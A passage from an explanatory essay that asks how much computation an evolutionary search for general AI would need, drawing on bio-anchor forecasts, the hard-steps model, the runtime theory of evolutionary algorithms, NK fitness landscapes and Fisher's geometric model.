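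The choice of search space raises a similar problem. Critics of Cotra's report have pointed out that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that can be searched efficiently and includes one that could scale up to general AI. Evolution already had a suitable space in the chemistry of cells and genes. Simulating that chemistry would take an infeasible amount of computation, and a simpler space might contain no such design or offer no path to it. Without a suitable space, $10^{41}$ FLOP would not guarantee success, even if someone could pay for it. The success of large neural networks suggests that they are a good place to look, but gradient descent found their weights, and random mutation might not have.

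### Does the figure say anything about engineered AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the whole comparison in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined series of debates with forecasters. He accepts that human brains show that the problem can be solved. But he argues that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that general AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. He thinks they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because people know less about how either uses it.

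In an imagined exchange with Yudkowsky, Moravec defends an estimate that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. He argues that if a process without foresight produced intelligence with that much computation, people with as much computation should not find it very hard to do the same. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same reasoning, supercomputers should already be better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

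Another imagined opponent has calculated that evolution used $10^{43}$ operations and concludes that general AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky replies that this figure was bound to overestimate the computation needed. Repeating evolution would take more computation than almost any other method anyone could propose, and its main attraction is that it requires no idea of how to design a mind. As people learn more, they find methods that need less computation. People in 2006 could therefore expect something to beat blind search without knowing which method it would be.

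Later events support Yudkowsky on the direction of the error. In a 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander describes models close to completing tasks that take people a day. The largest training runs behind such models used about a hundred-trillionth of Cotra's evolutionary total. Cotra's forecast, which put general AI around 2050, gave that anchor only 10% of the weight. Alexander instead traces the main error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more effective each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. But he also thinks Cotra was right that progress would follow measurable trends in computing, and finds no change of method by 2026 as radical as the one Yudkowsky seemed to expect.

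Today's models are hard to compare with evolution because they learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. Part of the $10^{41}$ therefore went into producing the training data. A search that started from random programs would not have this help. Yudkowsky's objection is also weaker against such a search than against forecasts of AI in general. Someone who proposes to repeat evolution will use computation in something like the way evolution did, so it is fair to ask how they would reduce the amount needed.

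### Every observer finds that evolution succeeded

All these estimates cover a single run of evolution, which succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom ask readers to imagine two kinds of universe, one where most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence and another where only one in $10^{1000}$ does. People in both universes would find that evolution produced intelligent life on their planet, because planets where it failed have no one to observe the failure. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

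How much one can infer despite this effect depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

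Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more people. Tails is therefore a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at the room number. Learning the number returns the odds to even.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours universes in which intelligence is common, because they contain far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that it could multiply the odds in favour of such universes by $10^{1000}$. Even if the biological evidence favoured, by a trillion trillion to one, a universe in which intelligence rarely evolves, someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. Many people will doubt the assumption for this reason. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance that infinitely many observers like us exist, then they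 certainly do.

Under self-sampling alone, every civilization in both universes will find that it evolved, so the fact that we evolved is no evidence either way. Evidence then has to come from biological facts that the selection effect does not guarantee.

### What evolved more than once

The selection effect guarantees only that each step needed for human intelligence happened once, among our own ancestors, so it does not guarantee intelligence in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and hide food from thieves. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

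Such cases of *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages evolve similar abilities, suggest that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals did not take extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom consider this useful evidence for AI because the problems engineers face probably resemble the later evolution of brains more than the origin of cells.

This evidence has limits. All these animals inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, and nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. The ancestor might also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins already present in a shared ancestor. An octopus brain may work in a way that could never be extended to human-level thought. No other living species has reached our level, though humans may have prevented that by taking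 over the niche.

### Counting the lucky steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligent life is probably very rare. He noticed that humans took nearly half of the Sun's expected lifetime to appear. He saw no reason for the two timescales to be so close, since biology and the physics of stars seemed to have little to do with each other. If intelligence normally evolved quickly, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. But if it normally takes far longer than a star lasts, the few planets where it evolves will tend to get it late.

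Carter went on to ask how many improbable events there had been. A *hard step* is a change that is necessary for intelligence but, as *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines it, unlikely to happen in the time available. If $n$ such steps must occur in order, the chance of completing them all by time $t$ grows roughly as $t^n$. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period $T$, the fraction that have done so by time $t$ is therefore

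$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}.$$

Recent estimates give Earth a little over a billion more habitable years, so about 80% of its habitable period has passed. With seven hard steps, $0.8^7$ is about 0.21, so 21% of the planets that complete every step would do so as early as Earth did. With a hundred steps, the figure falls to about two in ten billion. For a habitable period $T$ and $n$ hard steps, the average time left after the last step is $T/(n+1)$. With a period of 5.5 billion years and four steps, that is 1.1 billion years, close to what Earth has left. Carter first proposed one or two steps, assuming that life could continue for as long as the Sun burned steadily, and later raised the number to five or six.

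Shulman and Bostrom use this model to rule out the possibility that luck accelerated hundreds of separate improvements in the brain. If it had, we should have appeared much closer to the end of the habitable period. They also infer that at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. In the successful burglaries, a lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years will both seem to have taken around fifteen minutes. If one planet in a million gets past the hard steps, an evolutionary search that repeated them would need about a million runs, raising the computation from $10^{41}$ to $10^{47}$ FLOP.

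### The 2025 reassessment

There may have been no hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) examine the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the model predicts. Each also seems to have happened only once, which supporters of the model usually take as a sign that it was improbable.

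Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. Other lineages may have made the same change and died out without a trace. Plants and algae acquired their light-harvesting structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that the amoeba *Paulinella* had done something very similar within the past 140 million years. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years ago, nobody would have recognized them. The first lineage to succeed may also keep others out by occupying the niche, or destroy the conditions that made its own origin possible. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, ended the kind of atmosphere in which life began.

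In their alternative, complex life took billions of years to appear because it had to wait for oxygen and other global conditions to change, and it then appeared fairly predictably. They offer this as a testable rival to the hard-steps model and say they have not disproved that model.

Defenders of the older hard steps model think it still explains more. Andrew Watson, in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, argues that it is the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that roughly three to nine hard steps fit most of the facts, and that fewer would be enough if part of the time was spent waiting for the right environment.

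A computer search can skip many of the proposed hard steps, since software needs neither oxygen nor cells. The last candidate, the origin of human intelligence, matters most for AI, and all eight earlier studies surveyed by Mills and colleagues list it as a hard step. Mills and colleagues doubt even this one, because tool use, problem-solving and social learning all exist in other animals, and our ancestors may have driven similar species to extinction. One run's worth of evolution might be enough if they are right, but if they are wrong, we can't work out how many runs a search would need by counting the neurons that have lived on Earth.

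## How the size of the search space affects search time

Counting neurons shows how much computation one successful run of evolution used, but not how search time grows with the number of candidates. Mathematicians can calculate that growth for small artificial problems, although nobody can for possible minds. In those small problems, search time depends far more on whether partial success raises the score than on the number of candidates.

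### Four problems with equally many candidates

The simplest evolutionary algorithm has one parent and one child. It starts with a random string of $n$ bits as the parent. At each step it copies the parent, flipping each bit with probability $1/n$, and the child replaces the parent unless it scores lower. Theorists measure search time in trials, the number of children scored. The four problems below all have $n = 100$, so each has $2^{100}$ possible strings, and the best is the string of 100 ones. The problems differ only in how they score the strings.

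**Counting ones.** The score is the number of ones. If $m$ zeros remain, the algorithm improves when it flips one of them and leaves the other 99 bits alone. The probability of that is

$$m \cdot \frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1} \approx \frac{m}{en},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. The next improvement therefore takes about $en/m$ trials, which is 5 when 50 zeros remain and 270 when only one does. Adding up the waits gives roughly $en \ln n$, or 1,250 trials. This is a little too high, partly because some mutations correct several bits at once. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, derived a more exact formula, which gives about 1,070.

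The version described earlier, which flips exactly one bit each time, needs only about 450 tries. The present algorithm wastes more than a third of its tries on exact copies of the parent, but it can sometimes flip several bits at once, which matters in the third problem.

**Leading ones.** The score here is the number of ones before the first zero, so a string that begins 11101 scores 3 whatever comes later. To improve the score, the algorithm has to flip that first zero without changing the ones before it. This takes 100 trials on average at the start of the string and about 270 near the end, with an average of about 172 across all positions. Roughly half the bits are already ones by luck when the search reaches them, so the algorithm needs only about 50 of these flips, or about $50 \times 172 = 8{,}600$ trials in total. The exact formula, which *Improved Fixed-Budget Results via Drift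 Analysis* (2020) lists among the known results, comes to about $0.86n^2$.

Tuning the mutation rate shortens the search slightly. According to *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), the best fixed rate is about $1.59/n$, which lowers the search time to $0.77n^2$, or 7,700 trials for $n = 100$.

Suppose the score has a gap. It rises with the number of ones up to 95, but strings with 96 to 99 ones score lower than all the others, and the string of 100 ones scores highest. The search soon reaches 95 ones and stays at this local optimum until it flips the five remaining zeros and no other bits in a single step. The probability of that is $(1/100)^5 \times 0.99^{95}$, or about one in 26 billion, so the expected time is close to $en^5$ steps.

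Each extra bit in the gap multiplies the number of trials by about a hundred. A gap of two would take 27,000 trials and a gap of three about 2.7 million. The search time also depends on how long each trial takes to score. At a billion trials a second, 26 billion trials would take 26 seconds, but if each took an hour to score, a single computer would need three million years.

A larger population does not remove the problem. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) reports that standard mutation-based algorithms need at least on the order of $n^k$ trials to cross a gap of $k$ bits, however many parents and children they use. Mutation that occasionally flips many bits reduces the time by a factor that depends on $k$, but for a fixed gap the time still grows as $n^k$. One classic algorithm that uses crossover reduces this growth to $n^{k-1}$.

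In a needle-in-a-haystack problem, only the string of 100 ones scores anything. The search is no better than guessing, so it takes on the order of $2^{100}$ trials.

| Score | Trials for 100 bits | Trials for 200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ones | 1,070 | 2,500 |
| Ones before the first zero | 8,600 | 34,000 |
| Number of ones, with a gap of five | $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ | $8.5 \times 10^{11}$ |
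| A single needle | about $10^{30}$ | about $10^{60}$ |

Going from 100 to 200 bits squares the number of candidates. Search time then slightly more than doubles for counting ones, quadruples for leading ones and grows about 32-fold for the gap. These times are *polynomial*, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Only the needle takes *exponential* time, which multiplies by a constant factor with every added bit.

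A misleading score can be worse than an uninformative one. Suppose that each additional 1 in a 100-bit string lowers the score, except that the string of all 1s scores highest. The search will usually climb to the string of all 0s and then have to flip all 100 bits at once. Hwang and colleagues mention problems this hard, on which the algorithm takes on the order of $n^n$ trials. For 100 bits that is $10^{200}$, so trying every string would be far quicker.

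### No free lunch

Could a cleverer algorithm do well on all such problems? Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that none can if "all" includes every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. Let $f$ be one such assignment, $a$ a search algorithm, and $d_m^y$ the list of scores it has seen after trying $m$ different candidates. For any two algorithms,

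$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2).$$

Averaged over all possible problems, every algorithm has the same probability of producing any given list of scores. An algorithm that moves towards higher scores therefore does no better on average than one that moves towards lower scores or guesses at random.

A small example shows why. There are four two-bit strings, and if each can score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible problems. Suppose an algorithm has tried 00 and 01. Whatever they scored, four of the 16 problems are still possible, and the string 10 scores 1 in exactly two of them, so the scores so far don't help predict the next one. The same holds for longer strings, because almost all possible assignments of scores are random noise, in which the scores of neighbouring strings are unrelated.

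Wolpert and Macready point out that real problems are not drawn evenly from that collection. If you change one line of a working program, the result usually has more in common with the original than a random program does. An algorithm that exploits such regularities can do better than guessing on the problems people care about and worse on random noise, which people have no reason to search. The theorem also allows one algorithm to do slightly worse than another on many problems and much better on a few.

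So the theorem does not show that evolving general AI is infeasible. But Wolpert and Macready stress that knowing a problem has some structure is no reason to expect a particular algorithm to work, because the structure has to match the algorithm. Anyone who expects evolution to find general AI is therefore assuming that good and bad designs are arranged in a way that suits evolutionary search.

When a problem's structure is known, using it can make search far faster. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had language models design search algorithms and prove how long they take, with a computer checking the proofs. One test problem is equivalent to picking as many guests as possible from a hundred seated round a table in an unknown order, without picking two neighbours. The score is the number of guests picked, plus 100 if no two of them are neighbours.

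A random selection almost always includes neighbours, so the one-parent algorithm gains a point for each guest it adds, until it has picked everyone and scores 100. The best selections contain 50 guests and score 150, but to move on from the full selection, the algorithm must drop at least half the guests at once. Lehre proved that the algorithm's expected time is exponential.

Claude Fable 5.1 proposed picking two guests at a time. A pair scores 2 if they are neighbours and 102 if they are not, so the algorithm can use the scores to work out the seating order and then pick every second guest. This takes on the order of $n^2$ trials, or roughly 10,000 for a hundred guests. Although the model did not know the seating order, it had an exact definition of the problem, which nobody has for general intelligence.

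### When evolution needs exponential time

Opponents of evolutionary theory have tried to use the no-free-lunch theorems against it. William Dembski used them to argue that evolution can do no better than assembling organisms by chance. The usual reply is that evolution only has to work on biological landscapes, which tend to be fairly smooth. The biologist Claus Wilke makes this point in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014).

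Smoothness makes an enormous difference to search time. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) compares three ways of reaching a target sequence. Suppose that 100 letters of DNA, which has a four-letter alphabet, need to change, and that each wrong letter has a 1 in 400 chance per step of mutating to the right one. Blind search takes $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, steps. If selection can preserve correct letters but they have to arrive in a fixed order, the expected time is about 40,000 steps. If they can arrive in any order, it is only about 2,100, because all the letters can improve in parallel and no progress is lost.

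*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014), the paper that Wilke was criticizing, examines how long evolution takes to discover a new biological function, such as a gene that does something no existing gene does. It assumes a less favorable landscape, in which most sequences don't perform the function at all, so selection doesn't favor any of them over the others and the population drifts at random. The target is broad, because any sequence counts as a success if it differs from an ideal one in at most a fraction $c$ of its positions.

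The expected search time is exponential in the length of the sequence if $c$ is below 3/4, and polynomial otherwise. A random DNA sequence matches the ideal at about a quarter of its positions by chance, so it is wrong at about three quarters. Closer to the ideal, mutation tends to increase the number of wrong letters. When half the letters are wrong, for example, a mutation hits a wrong letter half the time but corrects it only one time in three, so the chance of progress is 1 in 6. The other half of the time it hits a right letter and always spoils it, so the population is three times as likely to move away from the target as towards it.

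For a sequence of 1,000 letters, about the average length of a bacterial gene, the expected time is about 2,700 steps when $c$ is 3/4 and about $10^{65}$ when $c$ is 1/2. Bacteria have had at most about $10^{14}$ generations. Running many searches in parallel hardly helps. Chatterjee and colleagues calculate that even $10^{24}$ independent populations would have less than one chance in $10^{26}$ of succeeding within $10^{14}$ generations.

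Selection does not always make the search fast, even when every step toward the target raises fitness. *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, the mathematical supplement, includes a model in which every correct bit raises fitness but harmful mutations sometimes survive. As the population nears the target, it has more correct bits that mutations can undo, until the losses balance the gains. If selection is too weak, this happens well short of the target, and going further takes exponential time. The one-parent algorithm avoids this by rejecting every child that scores lower, which is possible in an engineered search but not in nature.

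Chatterjee and colleagues propose a way around this problem called a *regeneration process*, in which something keeps producing new starting sequences only $k$ mutations from the target. Gene duplication could do this, because a cell with a spare copy of a working gene can tolerate changes to the copy. Most copies mutate away from the target and never reach it. But each has a chance of at least $(1/4L)^k$ of going straight to the target, where $L$ is the length of the sequence, and if it fails, another copy starts from the same place. About $L^{k+1}$ attempts are enough to make success almost certain, which is polynomial in $L$ as long as $k$ stays fixed.

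A single search that starts a few steps from the target still has an exponential expected time, because it will probably move away from it. A search that can repeatedly return to that good starting point avoids this problem, and a computer program can do this easily by saving a copy.

The distance still matters a great deal, as it did for the gap. With 1,000 letters, the guaranteed chance per attempt is one in 16 million if two mutations are missing, and about one in $10^{18}$ if five are missing. Polynomial time can still be far too long, as acknowledged in the supplement.

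Wilke objects that the negative result follows from the assumption of wide flat valleys, and that the positive one is close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds where the landscape allows it. Duplication helps only if the target is near an existing gene. Wilke also cites evidence that new genes and functions evolve more easily in nature than in the model. One study estimated that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, and bacteria in the laboratory have evolved new functions within thousands of generations. Wilke thinks the important open question is how close together different useful sequences are, which the paper does not try to answer.

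Wilke is right that we cannot determine what biological landscapes are like from mathematics alone. The calculation is still useful for planning a search, because it shows how little a wide target or many parallel runs, two obvious remedies for a flat landscape, may achieve. For general AI, the corresponding question is how many simultaneous changes separate a working program from a noticeably more intelligent one. The answer probably depends on how the program's parts interact and how it is encoded.

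### How learning turns a needle into a slope

Evolution can find even a single good solution in a large search space when the candidates can learn. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) demonstrated this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* by simulating organisms that each have a neural network with 20 possible connections. Each connection has its own gene, which makes the connection present (1), makes it absent (0), or lets the organism switch it on or off during its life (?). Only one of the $2^{20}$ possible settings of the connections, or about one in a million, gives any advantage.

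The organisms learn by trying random settings of their switches. An organism that finds the right network keeps it, and the sooner it finds it, the more offspring it tends to have. What it has learned does not pass into its genes, so its children inherit the same question marks and have to learn for themselves.

Suppose an organism can make 1,000 tries in its lifetime. If any of its fixed genes is wrong, it can never succeed. If all 20 genes are left to learning, it has about one chance in a thousand. With five genes correctly fixed and 15 left to learn, the chance is 3%. With ten fixed it is 62%, and with 15 it is practically certain. With learning, each correctly fixed gene improves the odds even before the others are fixed, so evolution can approach the solution gradually.

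The slope is also easy to find. If half of all genes start as question marks and the rest are evenly split between right and wrong, about one organism in 315 has no wrong genes.

In the simulation, the population found the good network after producing far fewer than $2^{20}$ organisms. Evolution without learning never solved the problem. Even if a perfect organism had appeared, mating would probably have scattered its genes, and on average it would have left less than one equally good descendant. With learning, an organism can lose a few correct genes and still do well. This also explains why the last few question marks disappeared slowly, since an organism with two or three switches to set learns them almost at once.

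This is an example of the *Baldwin effect*, named after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could steer evolution even if what an individual learns is not inherited. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) explains that learning makes a partial set of the required genes useful when it would otherwise be useless. The paper also considers cooperation between organisms.

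*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, a 1990 follow-up to the experiment, points out that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms search at random and don't really learn. This limitation is real, but it probably makes the result stronger, since Hinton and Nowlan argue that a better learning method would guide evolution even more effectively.

The amount of work is a more serious concern. A thousand organisms with up to a thousand tries each could make a million tries per generation, nearly as many as there are possible settings. Learning moves most of the testing from births to lifetimes, but it does not reduce the number of settings to test. Hinton and Nowlan reckon that a learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing a new organism, while taking much less time and energy. That is plausible for animals, but in a computer search the benefit depends on how much computation a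 lifetime of learning needs.

Hinton and Nowlan also concede that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise have no good path, and that nobody knows how common such landscapes are in nature. Their organisms also have the advantage of recognizing the right network when they find it. Without such a signal during its lifetime, an organism would not know which settings to keep, and Hinton and Nowlan note that this ability must exist before learning can guide evolution.

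## Why interacting parts make the search harder

The gap problem took so long because five bits had to change at once before the score improved. In real programs, gaps like this come from parts that depend on each other. Suppose one part of a program sends measurements to another as whole numbers. Switching only one of them to decimals breaks the program, but switching both makes it more accurate. Geneticists call this *epistasis*, meaning that the effect of changing one part depends on the state of others. This dependence was one of Clune's reasons for doubting that people could assemble a general AI by hand.

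Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, distinguishes three kinds of epistasis between two mutations. In *magnitude* epistasis, a mutation helps whether or not the other is present, but by a different amount. In *sign* epistasis, it helps in one case and harms in the other. The measurement example is *reciprocal sign* epistasis, because each change is harmful unless the other has already happened. A landscape without neutral mutations can have more than one peak only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis. But reciprocal sign epistasis doesn't guarantee a second peak, because a change to a third part may open another uphill path.

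*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment that measured how much epistasis restricts evolution. Biologists made all 32 combinations of five mutations in a bacterial gene that together give strong resistance to an antibiotic. The mutations can occur one at a time in 120 different orders, and resistance increased at every step in only 18 of them. Epistasis therefore blocked 85% of the direct routes, but evolution could still reach strong resistance by any of the other 18.

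### Kauffman's NK model

In the late 1980s the biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues devised a model with an adjustable amount of interaction between parts. A candidate has $N$ parts, each either 0 or 1. How much each part contributes to fitness depends on its own state and the states of $K$ other parts. The model assigns these contributions at random, and the candidate's fitness is their average.

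A case with $N = 3$ and $K = 1$ is small enough to work out by hand. Part A's contribution also depends on B, B's on C, and C's on A. To keep the arithmetic simple, the contributions are whole numbers and the fitness is their sum.

| Own state, partner's state | A (partner B) | B (partner C) | C (partner A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

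The string 000 scores 6 + 5 + 4 = 15. Switching on A alone gives 3 + 5 + 3 = 11, switching on B alone gives 8, and switching on C alone gives 12. So 000 is a local optimum, although 111 scores 24. The other three strings, 110, 101 and 011, score 12, 13 and 15. Switching on A lowers the score by 4 when B and C are off and raises it by 9 when they are on.

Suppose a hill climber starts from a random three-bit string and keeps flipping single bits, choosing at random among the flips that raise the score. It reaches 111 three times out of four and otherwise gets stuck at 000. A hundred independent copies of this system have 300 parts and $2^{100}$ local optima, or about $10^{30}$. The climber finds the best one with probability $0.75^{100}$, about one in three trillion.

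The one-parent algorithm from the previous section would still solve this problem in roughly a million trials. Flipping two bits at once turns 000 into 011, which scores the same 15, and a single flip then gives 111. The algorithm can repair each stuck copy in this way without disturbing the others. The difficulty of a search therefore depends less on the number of local optima than on how many parts have to change together and whether the search can fix one group without spoiling another.

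Both get worse as $K$ grows, because the groups overlap. At the extreme, $K = N-1$, every part affects every other part's contribution, so a single flip changes all the contributions and the new fitness has nothing to do with the old one. With random scores, a string beats all $N$ of its neighbours with probability $1/(N+1)$, so the expected number of local optima is

$$\frac{2^N}{N+1}.$$

That is about 50,000 for $N = 20$.

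These optima are also not very good. *Exploring Distributed Control with the NK Model* (2020) describes how they worsen as $K$ approaches $N$, an effect Kauffman called a "complexity catastrophe". If contributions range evenly from 0 to 1, an average string scores 0.5. With no interaction, the search can choose the better state of each part separately and reach about 0.67 for any $N$. With full interaction, a typical local optimum scores about 0.57 when $N$ is 100 and 0.53 when $N$ is 1,000, which is hardly better than a random string. At low $K$, however, the peaks are somewhat higher than with no interaction.

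The NK model assumes that interactions are random, but real ones may hinder the search less. Srivastava and colleagues report that several large measured landscapes, including one for a bacterial enzyme, have many peaks and yet allow uphill routes to the high ones from most starting points. In theory too, more ruggedness does not always mean fewer routes. In NK landscapes with small, fixed $K$, uphill paths between distant strings almost disappear as $N$ grows, because a few interacting parts can block the way whatever the state of the rest (as 000 does in the example). Completely random landscapes, which are more rugged, have more such paths. But even when a route to a high peak exists, a population may easily take a different one that ends at a lower peak. Even the largest measured landscapes also cover only a tiny part of a genome.

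### When even a local peak is too far away

Everything so far assumes that a search will at least reach a local optimum fairly soon. It will if the parts do not interact, because each of the $n$ parts has to change at most once. If the interactions form a tree, with no loops, any uphill climb takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ steps, or 5,050 for a hundred parts. If they form loops, a climb can repeatedly return some parts to the same settings, each time with a slightly different setting elsewhere, even though every step goes uphill.

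Kaznatcheev showed in 2019 that evolution can be extremely slow even on landscapes with a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis, where a population has nowhere to get stuck. On one such landscape with just 120 parts, a population making one improvement every second would need longer than the time since the Big Bang to reach the peak. A short route may exist, but the usual rule of taking the steepest step misses it.

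Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper proved that in some NK landscapes with $K = 2$, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. Computer scientists also widely believe that some problems of finding a local optimum have no efficient algorithm. If they are right, no evolutionary process, with or without crossover, can quickly reach a local peak on every such landscape.

Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, found that very little interaction can make an uphill search exponentially long. They built a chain of blocks with eight variables each, in which only neighbouring blocks interact. From one starting point, the length of every uphill path grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

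Mathematicians designed these worst cases to be hard, and nobody knows whether anything like them occurs in nature or in useful programs. In Kaznatcheev and Volgering's chain, some of the interactions roughly double in strength from one block to the next. With sixty blocks, the strongest is more than $10^{18}$ times the weakest, and any noise in the scores would hide the smaller gains. An algorithm that knows the connections can also solve such a chain efficiently without climbing. Since each block touches only its neighbours, the algorithm can work along the chain and keep the best solution for each possible state of the boundary. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) describes an easier class of landscapes, in which the parts depend on one another in a hierarchy and many kinds of hill climbing reach the peak quickly.

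Someone who wants open-ended search might even welcome fitness that never stops rising. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) suggests that landscapes on which evolution cannot settle at a peak lead to open-ended evolution. On these landscapes, fitness could keep rising for an astronomically long time, but the gains could be tiny and produce no new ability.

### Fisher's model and the cost of complexity

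A mutation can also be less likely to help because it changes many things at once. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, one for each trait. In his model, fitness depends only on the distance to a single best point, so there are no other local optima. The organism is at distance $d/2$ from the best point, and a mutation moves it a distance $r$ in a random direction.

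To see when a mutation helps, let $c$ be how far it moves the organism directly towards the best point. The rest of the movement is sideways, which takes the organism further away. By Pythagoras, the new squared distance is

$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^2 - dc + r^2,$$

so the mutation helps only if $c$ is greater than $r^2/d$. In many dimensions nearly all of a random movement is sideways. The useful part $c$ roughly follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $r/\sqrt{n}$. The chance of improvement is therefore about

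$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{d}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $x$.

| Number of traits | Chance of helping if $r = 0.1d$ | Chance of helping if $r = 0.02d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.26 |

Smaller mutations are more likely to help, and the chance approaches one half as $r$ approaches zero. Fisher concluded that adaptation relies mostly on small changes. But small changes bring small gains, and in nature a mutation with a slight advantage usually disappears by chance before it spreads.

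In 2000 the geneticist H. Allen Orr combined these effects. *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) traces his approach to earlier work by Motoo Kimura, who had combined Fisher's model with the probability that a mutation spreads. Orr calculated that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as $1/n$ as the number of traits $n$ grows, so an organism with ten times as many traits adapts at most a tenth as fast. He called this the *cost of complexity*. Rechenberg's result for engineered evolution has the same form, with progress per step inversely proportional to the number of variables.

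For a search aimed at general AI, this is a much milder problem than a wide gap, because the computation needed grows in proportion to the number of traits rather than exponentially. Still, for a network with a billion weights, it multiplies the computation by a billion.

### Does modularity remove the cost?

The usual reply to Orr is that real mutations do not change everything. A *modular* organism or program is made of groups of parts that interact strongly within each group and weakly between groups, so a mutation can change one group without changing the others.

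How much modularity helps depends on where the faults are. Suppose that 1,000 traits form a hundred modules of ten, and each mutation of size $0.1d$ affects only one module. If all the faults are in a single module, a mutation there helps with probability 0.38. Only one mutation in a hundred falls in that module, so the overall chance is 0.0038, about five times better than without modules. If the faults are spread evenly over all hundred modules, each module is only $0.05d$ from its own best state, so a step of $0.1d$ leaves it at least as far away and can never help. A mutation a tenth as large would help with probability 0.38, with or without modules.

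Modularity is therefore most useful to an organism or program that already works well and has to adapt in one respect. It is less useful when everything needs improving at once, as it does early in a search that starts from random programs.

The biological evidence is mixed. Jones, in *On the origin of complexity*, reports a study of yeast, worms and mice in which most mutations affected only a few traits. Mutations that affected more traits also had larger effects on each one, and the study concluded that organisms of intermediate complexity adapt fastest. But in *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast*, 85% of the first adaptive mutations in yeast evolving on limited glucose improved growth in two phases that biologists had thought were physiologically distinct. Later adaptation was more modular.

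Modules may be useful, but networks evolved for performance alone tend to become tangled, because selection favours a new connection that helps slightly even if it ties two functions together. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns in the left and right halves of an eight-pixel artificial retina and combine the results. When selection also favoured networks with fewer connections, the networks tended to split into modules and adapted faster to new tasks.

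*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that the same pressure, a cost on connections, produces hierarchy, in which modules contain smaller modules. Networks evolved without this cost did not become hierarchical, even when the task was hierarchical. Hierarchy also sped up adaptation after the experimenters controlled for modularity.

These networks were tiny, and the experimenters chose tasks that divide neatly into parts. Penalizing connections can help a search find such a division if one exists, but nobody knows whether general intelligence divides that way.

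### Building blocks and crossover

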